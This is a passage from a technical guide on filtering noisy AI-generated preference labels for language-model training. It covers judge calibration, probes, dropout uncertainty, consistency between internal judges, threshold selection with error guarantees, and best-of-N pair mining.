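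| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77–85% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39 | 47 | 45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42–43% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

High confidence was a poor sign of accuracy in the weaker judges. When stated confidence was above 90% or below 10%, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 54%. Llama's accuracy is below chance, and Mistral Nemo's was about 20%. Either these judges consistently preferred the wrong answer, or the scoring counted unusable outputs as mistakes, so their calibration errors may reflect more than overconfidence. The most accurate judges had the smallest calibration errors. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

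If the label comes from a reward model or an implicit reward, the margin gives a confidence of $\sigma(|r_1 - r_2|)$, again with no extra computation. For an implicit reward, this confidence depends on the constant $\beta$: doubling $\beta$ doubles every margin and makes every label look more certain without changing any of them. The slope $a$ in Platt scaling corrects for this, but not for a bias towards length. An implicit reward adds up log-probability differences over all the tokens in a response, so a long response can gain a wide margin from many small differences, as the 1915 answer did.

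The level of the rewards can matter as well as the gap between them. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten solutions to each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. They scored the solutions with a reward model and compared the scores with the solutions' correctness. Over ten repetitions, solutions with high or low rewards had a fairly consistent success rate, while the rate for middling rewards varied more.

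The researchers then looked for a selection rule that would make rewards a better guide to correctness. They grouped solutions with similar rewards, averaged each group, and measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in average correctness that a straight-line fit to the rewards explains. $R^2$ rose from 0.886 to 0.952 when they kept only the best- and worst-scoring responses to each prompt, but fell to 0.454 when they kept only the best. These changes partly reflect the spread of rewards, since a wider spread raises $R^2$ even when the reward model is no more accurate. But filtering also improved the trained models, with reported gains of 7.9% on HumanEval and 10.0% on harder contest problems.

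Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single responses, not preference pairs. Their observation suggests that, for pairs, a margin of 0.2 may be more trustworthy between rewards of 0.95 and 0.75 than between 0.6 and 0.4. A developer can check this by sorting the trusted pairs by reward level as well as margin.

### Asking the judge again

A common check for position bias is to present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge picks the same response both times, the label stands, and otherwise the pair is doubtful. If the judge outputs probabilities, averaging each response's probability over the two orders gives a finer measure.

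Li reports that reward models on JudgeBench picked the same response 99–100% of the time after the two responses switched places. Prompted judges ranged from 40% for JudgeLM-7B to 85% for OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. A judge choosing at random would match its first answer on half of the pairs, so 40% indicates that position strongly influences the choice. The check rules out little besides position bias. A judge that always prefers the longer response passes every time, and a reward model that scores each response separately passes almost by design.

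Tian and colleagues' ten-answer test is an example of repeated sampling, which relies on some randomness in the judge's output. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one. Repeated sampling reveals verdicts that depend on chance, but not mistakes the judge makes consistently. GPT-4o's 47-point error in the table above means its ten answers nearly always agreed, even though half its verdicts were wrong.

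The direction of the error can also vary between judges. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found that repeated sampling made Llama judges overconfident and Qwen judges underconfident, so a confidence threshold that suits one judge may be wrong for another.

### Asking other judges

A second judge adds information when its mistakes differ from those of the first. If two judges are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and their errors are independent, the accuracy on the pairs where they agree is

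$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

Two judges that are each right 70% of the time and err independently agree on 58% of pairs, and are right on 84% of those. If the second judge is only guessing, accuracy on the agreed pairs is still $p$, so keeping only those pairs throws away half the data for no gain. Shared biases also reduce the gain, for the same reason they make an audit underestimate the noise rate. The second judge can be an unrelated model, a model trained alongside the first, or an earlier version of the same model, as in CREAM.

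With more judges, the developer can weight each vote by $\log\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}$, where $a_k$ is judge $k$'s accuracy on the trusted set. The difference between the two responses' weighted totals is the log-odds that the label is right. Li points out that a judge with 30% accuracy is as informative as one with 70%, because its weight is negative and its votes count in reverse. However, the formula assumes the judges are independent. When Li combined the 38 JudgeBench judges in nearly this way, 87% of pairs had a confidence of at least 0.9, but the combined verdict was right on only 78% of those. Related judges that repeat the same mistake can cause such overconfidence.

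Tian and colleagues gave the judges' verdicts and written explanations to another language model, which made the final decision. Qwen3-235B-A22B reached 86% accuracy in this role with a calibration error of 6 points, compared with 80% and 11 points for a majority vote. GPT-4o reached only 50% accuracy, so the final model has to be good enough to weigh the explanations.

### Reading the judge's hidden states

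A judge's activations may indicate that a verdict is shaky even when its answer does not. Radharapu and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations. They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the judge's output and trained the probe to predict whether the verdict was correct. The training minimised the Brier score,

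$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability that verdict $i$ is correct and $y_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The labelled pairs came from PPE, a collection of about 23,000 pairs with human votes or checkable answers. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the calibration errors in points were:

| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten answers | Probe |
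|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 12.1 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |

The probe needs only one answer from the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of sampling ten answers. It did worse on RewardBench, where the pairs are easier. The judges were right more often there, so their usually overconfident estimates were closer to their actual accuracy, and the probe's estimates were too low.

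Good calibration did not guarantee that a probe could separate right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the probes for seven judges had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.71, so for some judges a filter based on the probe would be little better than a random one. The AUROCs for stated confidence ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. A probe also requires access to the judge's internals and a set of verdicts known to be right or wrong. Radharapu and colleagues warn that it may need retraining when the judge changes, which in self-training can happen every round.

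### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. If the developer leaves it on at prediction time, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the predictions measures uncertainty. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) bases a self-training loop on this measure.

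Their method, UPO, uses three models. A language model writes at least four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranks them. The researchers pair responses from the top half of the ranking with responses from the bottom half, so six responses give at most nine pairs instead of all 15 possible pairs. The third model, the estimator, takes a prompt and a pair of responses and outputs the probability that the reward model's order is right. It starts as a copy of the language model with a classification output, and the researchers train it on an initial set of labelled pairs.

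The estimator reads each new pair $T = 10$ times with different units switched off. If $p_t$ is its probability on pass $t$, $\bar p$ is the average and $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, the uncertainty score is

$$B = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

This quantity is called the information gain. If all ten passes give 0.6, the two terms are equal and $B$ is zero. If five passes give 0.95 and five give 0.25, the average is still 0.6 but $B$ is 0.29. UPO is more likely to select a pair when $B$ is low, though it also includes a few uncertain pairs.

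The score measures only how much the estimator's probability varies between passes. It is also zero when all ten passes give 0.5, which means the estimator rates the label as equally likely to be right or wrong, and when all ten give 0.05, which means it rates the label as very likely wrong. Developers who use this score should therefore also check the average probability.

Wang and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and used UltraFeedback as the labelled data. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the advantage of long answers, was 9.1% after ordinary DPO and 13.0% after three rounds of UPO. Without the estimator, the loop reached only 10.8%, so the estimator accounts for more than half of the gain. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the full method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.9%, but without the estimator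 accuracy fell to 87.1%.

The researchers also compared ways of selecting pairs on three sets of 200 examples with known answers. Selecting by the estimator's certainty left fewer wrong labels than selecting at random or by the widest reward margin. The reported reductions ranged from about 3% to more than 20%.

UPO's loss includes a weight $\alpha$ for the possibility that a label is wrong, but the published formula is probably a misprint. The paper gives $\alpha = 1/(1+P)$, where $P$ is the pair's share of the total sampling weight. With thousands of pairs, $P$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is close to 1, which would reverse nearly every label and contradict the paper's own explanation. Removing the weight lowered the win rate by only 0.3 points. UPO also updates the estimator every round along with the other two models, so the estimator could learn from wrong labels that it failed to catch.

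### Keeping pairs on which two internal judges agree

A developer can get a preference label from a language model trained with DPO by asking it which response is better or by calculating its implicit reward for each response. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in Mistral 7B, trained with Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. In each of three rounds, the labels disagreed on 48–52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

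The researchers' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, trains the two judges to agree and runs DPO only on pairs where they do. In each round, the model writes four responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and the researchers pick two of the four at random. They do not label the pairs in advance. At every training step, the current model judges the pair by both routes. The prompted judgement averages over two wordings and both orders of the responses, and in later rounds a penalty on length offsets the preference for long answers. The loss for a pair is

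$$\mathbb{1}[\text{labels agree}]\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they do not. The consistency loss pulls each judge's probability towards the other's, but only when the judge it moves towards has a confidence above 0.7. It also favours definite predictions, because otherwise both judges could agree by settling at 0.5.

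After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%. The alternatives gained much less:

| Source of the labels | Win rate after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Prompted judgement alone | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward alone | 14.2% |
| Separate reward model | 15.9% |
| Both internal judges, trained to agree | 24.9% |

Average response length doubled over the same period, so some of the gain could still come from length if the benchmark doesn't fully adjust for it. Both parts of the method contributed. In the last round, the model started at 18.5% and reached 22.4% without DPO on the agreed pairs and 22.7% without the consistency loss.

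On RewardBench, labels on which the two judges agreed were more accurate than either judge's labels alone. The consistency loss could eventually make agreement a weaker signal, because two judges trained to match each other no longer make independent errors. Zhou and colleagues saw no sign of this in three rounds. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the agreed pairs rose each round, whereas it gradually fell under ordinary self-rewarding. In a longer run, a developer should keep measuring that accuracy on the trusted set, because agreement will rise whether or not the labels improve.

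### When the model's own labels are no better than chance

Confidence in a verdict is useful only if the verdicts contain some information. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, asked five models to relabel three preference datasets in a study from August 2026. The models matched the original labels at these rates:

| Model | Nectar | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF |
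|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.8% | 50.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.7% | 54.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.0% | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 89.9% | 71.2% | 47.2% |

The two smallest models did no better than chance on any dataset, and no model beat chance on HH-RLHF, where the labels are subjective. Automatically tuning the judging prompt changed the smallest model's results by at most 0.2 points. For larger models, the failure on HH-RLHF may depend on the set-up, since the Qwen and Gemma judges in Song and colleagues' audit matched about 63% of that dataset's test labels.

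If every verdict is a coin toss, no confidence score computed from the verdicts can help. A calibrated score would be 0.5 for every pair, so any threshold above that would discard the whole dataset. An uncalibrated score might keep some pairs, but their labels would be just as random. An overall accuracy of 50% can also come from a mixture, such as 70% on one kind of prompt and 30% on another. The developer can tell the two cases apart by measuring accuracy on the trusted set for each confidence band and type of prompt.

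The models' activations contained information missing from their answers. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. The probe scores both responses and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, whereas Radharapu and colleagues' probe estimates whether a judge's verdict is right. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe matched 57–62% of the labels in HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with one another about 63% of the time. The researchers then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs for training, a technique they call activation-based label propagation.

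Labels of that quality have a noise rate of about 40%, and Gao and colleagues found that training still helped at that rate. On HH-RLHF, DPO on the probe's labels beat DPO on the 500 original labels for four of the five models, according to an AI judge. For Qwen 3 14B, the version trained on the probe's labels won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 28.6%. The advantage disappeared once the rival model was trained on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, so the method mainly suits developers who cannot collect that many.

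Galatolo and Beloucif also examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The average activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly in a pretrained Llama model, but much less or not at all in the version that had gone through standard preference training. A developer who wants to learn a particular group's preferences may therefore get better labels from a probe on the pretrained model than from one on the model being aligned.

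## Setting the threshold

Once every pair has a confidence score, the developer has to choose a threshold and discard the pairs that score below it. A higher threshold usually leaves a smaller share of wrong labels, but it also discards many correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the kind of error in the data.

### One cut, three kinds of error

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 preference pairs, 2,000 at each of five confidence levels: 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. If the judge is calibrated, 25% of the labels are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 4,000 pairs, with 10% of their labels wrong. It discards the other 6,000, of which 3,900 were labelled correctly.

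If the scores were the same but the errors were uniform random flips at a rate of 25%, every bin would have the same error rate. The developer would discard 6,000 pairs, and 25% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

In a third case, 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs are systematic errors to which the judge gives a confidence of 0.95, perhaps because it overrates long answers. The other 8,000 follow the calibrated bins. Overall, 40% of the labels are wrong. A cut at 0.8 removes 4,800 pairs but none of the systematic errors, so the error rate rises to about 45%. A stricter cut makes it worse:

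| Cut | Pairs kept, calibrated or uniform | Wrong, calibrated | Wrong, uniform flips | Pairs kept, systematic | Wrong, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 25% | 25% | 10,000 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 8,000 | 20% | 25% | 8,400 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 6,000 | 15% | 25% | 6,800 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 10% | 25% | 5,200 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 5% | 25% | 3,600 | 58% |

Even with a calibrated judge, the best cut depends on whether the developer can replace the discarded pairs. If new pairs are easy to generate, the error rate matters most and a high cut makes sense. If the supply is fixed, the developer can roughly weigh quantity against quality using Im and Li's factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for the extra data that noise can require. By this measure, $n$ pairs with noise rate $\varepsilon$ are equivalent to about $n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. The unfiltered set is equivalent to 2,500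 clean pairs, and cuts at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 change this to 2,940, 2,560 and 1,620 respectively. Under uniform flips, a cut at 0.8 reduces the equivalent number from 2,500 to 1,000.

### A simulated sweep of thresholds

Gao and colleagues tested this trade-off in their simulation of noisy labels. They filtered the pairs at thresholds from 0.5, which removes nothing, to 0.99, without replacing the removed pairs. Each 0.1 increase in the threshold removed almost a fifth of the data, much as in the five-bin example.

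Filtering did not help against random flips at any threshold. A threshold of 0.8 improved the trained model at every noise rate on both tasks when the noise was flips on close pairs or errors from an inaccurate reward model, although it removed more than half of the pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that the results got worse for every kind of noise.

These gains are probably larger than they would be in a real self-training loop, because the confidence came from the gold reward model. The same model's scores also defined the right answers and determined which responses won in the final evaluation. A developer with such a model would use it to label the data. In self-training, the confidence usually comes from the judge that made the errors.

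The published formula sets the confidence to $\sigma(r^*(y_w) - r^*(y_l))$, where $r^*$ is the gold score. This confidence must measure how far apart the two responses' scores are, regardless of which one was marked as chosen. If $y_w$ were the marked response, every flipped pair would score below 0.5 and the filter would catch all the random flips, but Gao and colleagues found that the share of random flips stayed the same at every threshold. This score can find close pairs but not careless clicks. To catch those, the developer needs a score for the marked order, from a judge that did not supply the mark.

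### A fixed cut over several rounds

He et al. used a fixed threshold of 0.8 in their semi-supervised loop for training reward models. In each round, the current model labelled the whole unlabelled pool again and kept the labels that passed the threshold. Of the three models they trained, Llama 3 8B gained the most on RewardBench. The others were Gemma 2B, which started from a quarter of the human labels, and PairRM, a ready-made reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, which received no new human labels.

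| Model and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, average | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2B, Chat Hard | 36.0% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 2B, pseudo-labels in training data | 0% | 43.5% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, average | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Chat Hard | 40.8% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
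| Llama 3 8B, pseudo-labels in training data | 0% | 54.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% | 0% |
| PairRM, average | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |
| PairRM, Chat Hard | 53.3% | 43.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | – |
| PairRM, pseudo-labels in training data | – | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

More labels passed the threshold as the models became more confident. For Llama, the number rose from about 51,000 in the first round to 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third, out of roughly 656,000 unlabelled pairs. For PairRM, it rose from 153,000 to 281,000 out of 990,000. The extra labels greatly reduced the human labelling needed. With a sixteenth of the human labels and three rounds of self-training, Llama scored about the same as it did with a quarter of the labels and no self-training, which was 83.7%.

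Chat Hard is the RewardBench category in which the better answer tends to be the simpler one, and guessing scores 50%. Gemma stayed well below that throughout. It did no better with all the human labels, so the filter is unlikely to be the main cause. PairRM's result is more worrying, because it trained only on its own labels. Its Chat Hard score fell by ten points while its average rose by twelve, mostly because its safety score rose from 39.8% to 88.9%. Llama's Chat Hard score rose overall across the three rounds, but it fell by five points in the last one while its average was still improving.

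He and colleagues explain the pattern by a conflict between Chat Hard and the ordinary Chat category, which favours longer answers. A small model may not have the capacity to do well on both. A bias towards longer answers would also produce confident errors, which a threshold of 0.8 would not remove, as in the third case of the five-bin example. Under either explanation, a developer could not have seen the problem with PairRM from its average score.

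The experiments tested only a threshold of 0.8 and included no run without a threshold. The results show that the loop can work at that value, but they give little evidence about whether it was the right choice.

### Percentile and moving cuts

A percentile cut keeps a set share of the pairs, such as the most confident 40%. In the five-bin example, this keeps the same pairs as a fixed cut at 0.8, but the two cuts can keep different pairs in later rounds. Suppose training makes the judge more confident but no more accurate, so the pairs at 0.75 move up to 0.82 while the bins stay in the same order. The fixed cut now keeps 6,000 pairs with 15% wrong, while the percentile cut still keeps 4,000 with 10% wrong.

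The percentile cut still discards 60% of the pairs when the judge really improves, however good those pairs are. It also keeps 40% of the labels from a judge whose labels are random, whereas a fixed cut on a calibrated score would reject them all.

Thresholds that change during training come from image classification, although *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) keeps its threshold fixed. It trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The model first predicts the class of a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image. If its confidence is at least 0.95, it learns to predict the same class for a heavily distorted copy. Few images pass the threshold early in training, but more pass as the model becomes more confident. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that comes "for free".

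They also varied the threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, using 250 labels. The error rate was lowest at 0.95, at 4.8%, and hardly changed at 0.97 or 0.99. Low thresholds raised it by more than 1.5 percentage points. A strict threshold does little harm in that setting, because an image that fails today can still pass the next time the model sees it. The same is true of the loop in He et al., which relabels one fixed pool. A loop that writes new responses every round doesn't return to the pairs it has discarded.

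A single threshold can leave too few training examples for the classes that are hard for a model to learn. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, 2021) gives each class its own threshold and adjusts it throughout training. The adjustment depends on how well the model has learned the class, which *Exploring the Boundaries of Semi-Supervised Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) defines as the number of images the model assigns to that class with confidence above the usual threshold. With four labels per class, FlexMatch made 14% fewer errors than FixMatch on CIFAR-100 and 19% fewer on STL-10, which are both harder image sets.

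Preference pairs have no classes in this sense, because "the first response is better" becomes "the second is better" when the responses are swapped. The nearest equivalent is the type of prompt. If a judge's confidence is about 0.95 on coding questions and 0.65 on creative writing, a single threshold of 0.8 removes all the creative writing pairs. A lower threshold for creative writing would keep them, but about 35% of their labels would be wrong even if the judge is calibrated.

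Counting confident predictions is also risky here, because a topic on which the judge is confidently wrong will look well learned. It is safer to set each topic's threshold using the judge's accuracy on trusted pairs from that topic.

### A cut with an error guarantee

A developer with a trusted set can choose the threshold from measured errors instead of guessing. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) designed a procedure that keeps the error rate among accepted pairs below a target with a stated probability. They built it for evaluating models, but it applies equally to a judge that labels training data.

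1. Draw a random sample of the pairs to be filtered and collect human labels for them. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. Run the judge on the sample and record its label and confidence for each pair.
3. Choose the highest acceptable error rate among kept pairs, $\alpha$, and the acceptable risk of missing that target, $\delta$. Jung and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.1.
4. List the candidate cuts from highest to lowest before looking at the errors.
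5. At the highest cut $\lambda$, count the sample pairs that pass, $n$, and the wrong labels among them, $k$. Then calculate an upper bound on the true error rate:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

6. If the bound is no higher than $\alpha$, move to the next cut down and repeat. Stop at the first cut that fails.
7. Use the last cut that passed on the rest of the data. If none passed, accept no labels from this judge.

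The bound in step 5 is the highest error rate at which a sample with $k$ or fewer mistakes would still turn up at least 10% of the time. For the calibrated five-bin example, a trusted set of 500 would have 100 pairs in each bin. If the errors match their expected numbers, the results are:

| Cut | Sample pairs kept | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 9.1% |
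| 0.8 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 13.3% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 45 | 15% | 18.0% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 80 | 20% | 22.8% |

With a target of 15%, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.8 pass and 0.7 fails, so the developer chooses 0.8 and keeps 4,000 of the 10,000 pairs. With a target of 10%, only 0.9 passes, which leaves 2,000 pairs. Using the observed rate would have allowed 0.8 for the 10% target too, but an observed rate is lower than the true rate about half the time.

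The procedure also detects the two cases in which filtering fails. About 25 of the 100 most confident sample pairs are wrong under uniform flips, and more than half are wrong under the systematic errors. The first cut fails in both cases, so the developer learns that the confidence score is no use for filtering. This check works only if the trusted labels do not share the judge's bias.

The highest cut must leave enough sample pairs for it to be able to pass. With a target of 10% and $\delta = 0.1$, it needs at least 22 pairs, even if none of them contains a mistake.

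Jung and colleagues compared the procedure with simpler rules over 1,000 random splits of the data into trusted and test pairs. The simpler rules used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, while the full procedure began with cheaper models and passed doubtful pairs on to GPT-4 Turbo.

| Way of choosing the cut | TL;DR, target 90% correct: pairs kept | Runs that met the target | Chatbot Arena, target 85% correct: pairs kept | Runs that met the target |
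|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Setting the threshold at a confidence of 0.85 and assuming that meant 85% accuracy almost never worked on Chatbot Arena. Setting it from the observed error rate worked about half the time, as expected.

The number of pairs that pass the threshold depends on the confidence score. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge five times, each time with a different person's example judgements, and averaged the probabilities. On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error from 22 points to under 10. People also disagreed more about the pairs that the procedure rejected. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on accepted pairs, so many of the rejected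 pairs were probably ambiguous.

The guarantee assumes that the trusted pairs come from the same source as the rest. When Jung and colleagues drew the trusted pairs from one group of models and the test pairs from another, the procedure still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it kept slightly fewer pairs. They did not test what happens when the judge also changes, as it can in self-training. A developer should therefore repeat the procedure with fresh trusted pairs after each update of the judge. The guarantee also covers only the average over all kept pairs, so one topic can have a much higher error rate than the target.

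Later results were less reassuring. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, applied the procedure to four datasets with newer open models, a target of 85% correct and 500 trusted pairs. They also trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. It takes in the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example judgements, and it learns to rank the pairs on which the judge matches people above those on which it does not. The training took about 3,000 extra examples per dataset. These are the shares of runs that met the target, when the planned share was at least 90%:

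| Judges and confidence score | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-OSS 120B; Jung and colleagues' score | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| The same judges; trained score | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B; trained score | 82.1% | 42.8% | 77.9% | 64.3% |

Jin and colleagues blame the confidence scores. They argue that the procedure assumes errors become rarer as confidence rises, and that this assumption is false for some data.

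This is probably not the whole explanation, because the sequential test does not strictly need that assumption. The procedure can choose a cut whose true error rate is too high only if the highest such cut on the list passes the test, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$ whatever the order of the scores. A poor score should make the test stop early and keep few pairs. Yet with the judges' plain token probabilities, the first set of judges kept 59% of HH-RLHF and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. Something else probably went wrong, perhaps in how the cuts for three successive judges were combined. A developer who relies on the guarantee should check the result on a second trusted sample.

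### Taking the best and worst of many responses

All of these cuts work on a fixed set of pairs. A developer who can generate more responses can also look for pairs that are easier to label. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) did this in *West-of-N* to train reward models. They trained a first judge on half of the human labels in a dataset. For each remaining prompt, they sampled $N = 64$ responses from the language model and used the judge in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst, which formed the new pair. They trained the final reward model on equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs.

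They could then also apply a percentile cut, ranking the new pairs by the judge's confidence and keeping the top share. They chose the share that gave the best results on validation data. Filtering improved the reward model further, and discarding pairs did little harm because the supply was large.

The results on TL;DR show why the choice of pairs matters. Accuracy is the share of held-out human labels that the reward model matched. Win rate is how often the response that the reward model ranked highest out of 64 beat a single response from the same language model.

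| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs with the judge's labels | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Self-training on unselected pairs made the model slightly worse, while training on pairs of the best and worst responses clearly improved it. The gains were larger when the first judge was more accurate.

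A simple model helps explain why preference labels are more reliable when two responses differ more in quality. Suppose a judge's score is a response's true quality plus random noise, and the noise has the same spread as true quality does across responses. Given two random responses, the judge prefers the worse one 25% of the time. If it scores 64 responses and we pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the order is wrong well under 1% of the time, because the true gap between those two is usually much wider.

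But suppose the extra part of the score favors longer responses, regardless of quality. The labels are still nearly always right, but the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one in almost every pair. A model trained on those pairs would learn to write longer responses as well as better ones, and an audit that counted only wrong labels would miss the problem.

Pace and colleagues also proved that if the judge's preference probability is never off by more than $e$ for any pair, then as $N$ grows, the chosen response is truly better with probability at least $1 - 2e$. The bound subtracts $e$ twice because the judge may overrate the selected pair and underrate the best pair available. The proof assumes that some pair has a winner beyond doubt. The limit on $e$ is hard to meet because it must hold for every possible pair, and a large $N$ makes extreme judgements more likely to be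 selected. If the judge wrongly prefers even one type of answer with 95% confidence, $e$ can be as large as 0.95, and the bound then guarantees nothing. In practice, GPT-4 rated the labels as more accurate as $N$ increased, with no downturn up to 64.

### False positives as the number of samples grows

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, argue against large $N$ in mathematical reasoning. There the judge is a verifier, a program that checks a solution against the known answer. It can pass a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, which is a false positive. If the model solves a problem correctly with probability $p$ and the verifier passes a share $f$ of bad solutions, the share of accepted solutions that are bad is

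$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

If a filter accepts every correct solution and a fraction $f = 0.05$ of incorrect ones, about 5% of accepted solutions are incorrect for a problem that the model solves half the time, and 49% for one that it solves one time in twenty. A training pair needs one accepted and one rejected solution. With two attempts per problem, most of the hardest problems produce no accepted solution and drop out. With 16 attempts, many of them enter the training data with a solution that may have passed by luck.

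To check this, Rao and colleagues asked human experts to examine accepted solutions. The experts found 28% to be false positives when a problem had needed two attempts to produce a usable pair, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. AI judges flagged far fewer, though their rates also rose with the number of attempts. Qwen 2.5 72B flagged 7%, 10% and 13%, so an audit by that model would have missed most of the false positives.

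The effect on the trained model is less clear. After training on the original answers, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 21.7% on five mathematics tests with two samples per problem and 20.7% with 16. Qwen 3 4B did slightly better with 16 samples, averaging 57.8% against 56.7% with two.

Rao and colleagues then replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". The model found a solution matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases with 16 samples and in 4.3% with two. Yet after four rounds, the model with 16 samples scored 19.1% and the one with two scored 12.7%. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of data, since two samples yielded about 3,700 pairs and 16 yielded about 14,800. Their method takes two samples and, if both fail, has the model correct one using the reference answer. It reached 20.4%.

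These findings are compatible with those of Pace and colleagues because increasing $N$ has a different effect in each case. In *West-of-N*, every prompt yields a pair at any $N$, and more samples widen the gap between its two responses. With a verifier, more samples add problems that would otherwise have yielded nothing, and accepted solutions are least reliable on those problems. A developer who uses a verifier can record how many attempts each problem needed and treat that number as another confidence score. To set a limit, the developer can have people check a sample of accepted solutions at each number of attempts.

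## Checking whether the filter removes correct but hard pairs

A threshold high enough to remove many wrong labels also removes correct ones, including 3,900 pairs in the five-bin example. This matters little if the lost pairs resemble the ones that remain, but if they come mostly from subjects that are difficult for the judge, such as mathematics or translation, the next model gets little training in those subjects. Researchers disagree about whether to keep such pairs. A developer can test this on a particular dataset by relabelling a sample of the discarded pairs and repeating the training with them restored.

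### Three causes of a doubtful score

Low confidence, a small margin and a high loss can each come from a wrong label, a hard pair or an ambiguous one. A judge that misses the dropped minus sign in one of two long derivations may guess between them with a confidence of 0.55, whether the guess is right or wrong. It may have the same confidence in its choice between the two answers about necklaces.

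A high loss means that the label conflicts with a model's own ranking. The label may be wrong, or it may be right but the pair too hard for the model. If the pair is ambiguous, the label is close to arbitrary and will contradict the model about half the time.

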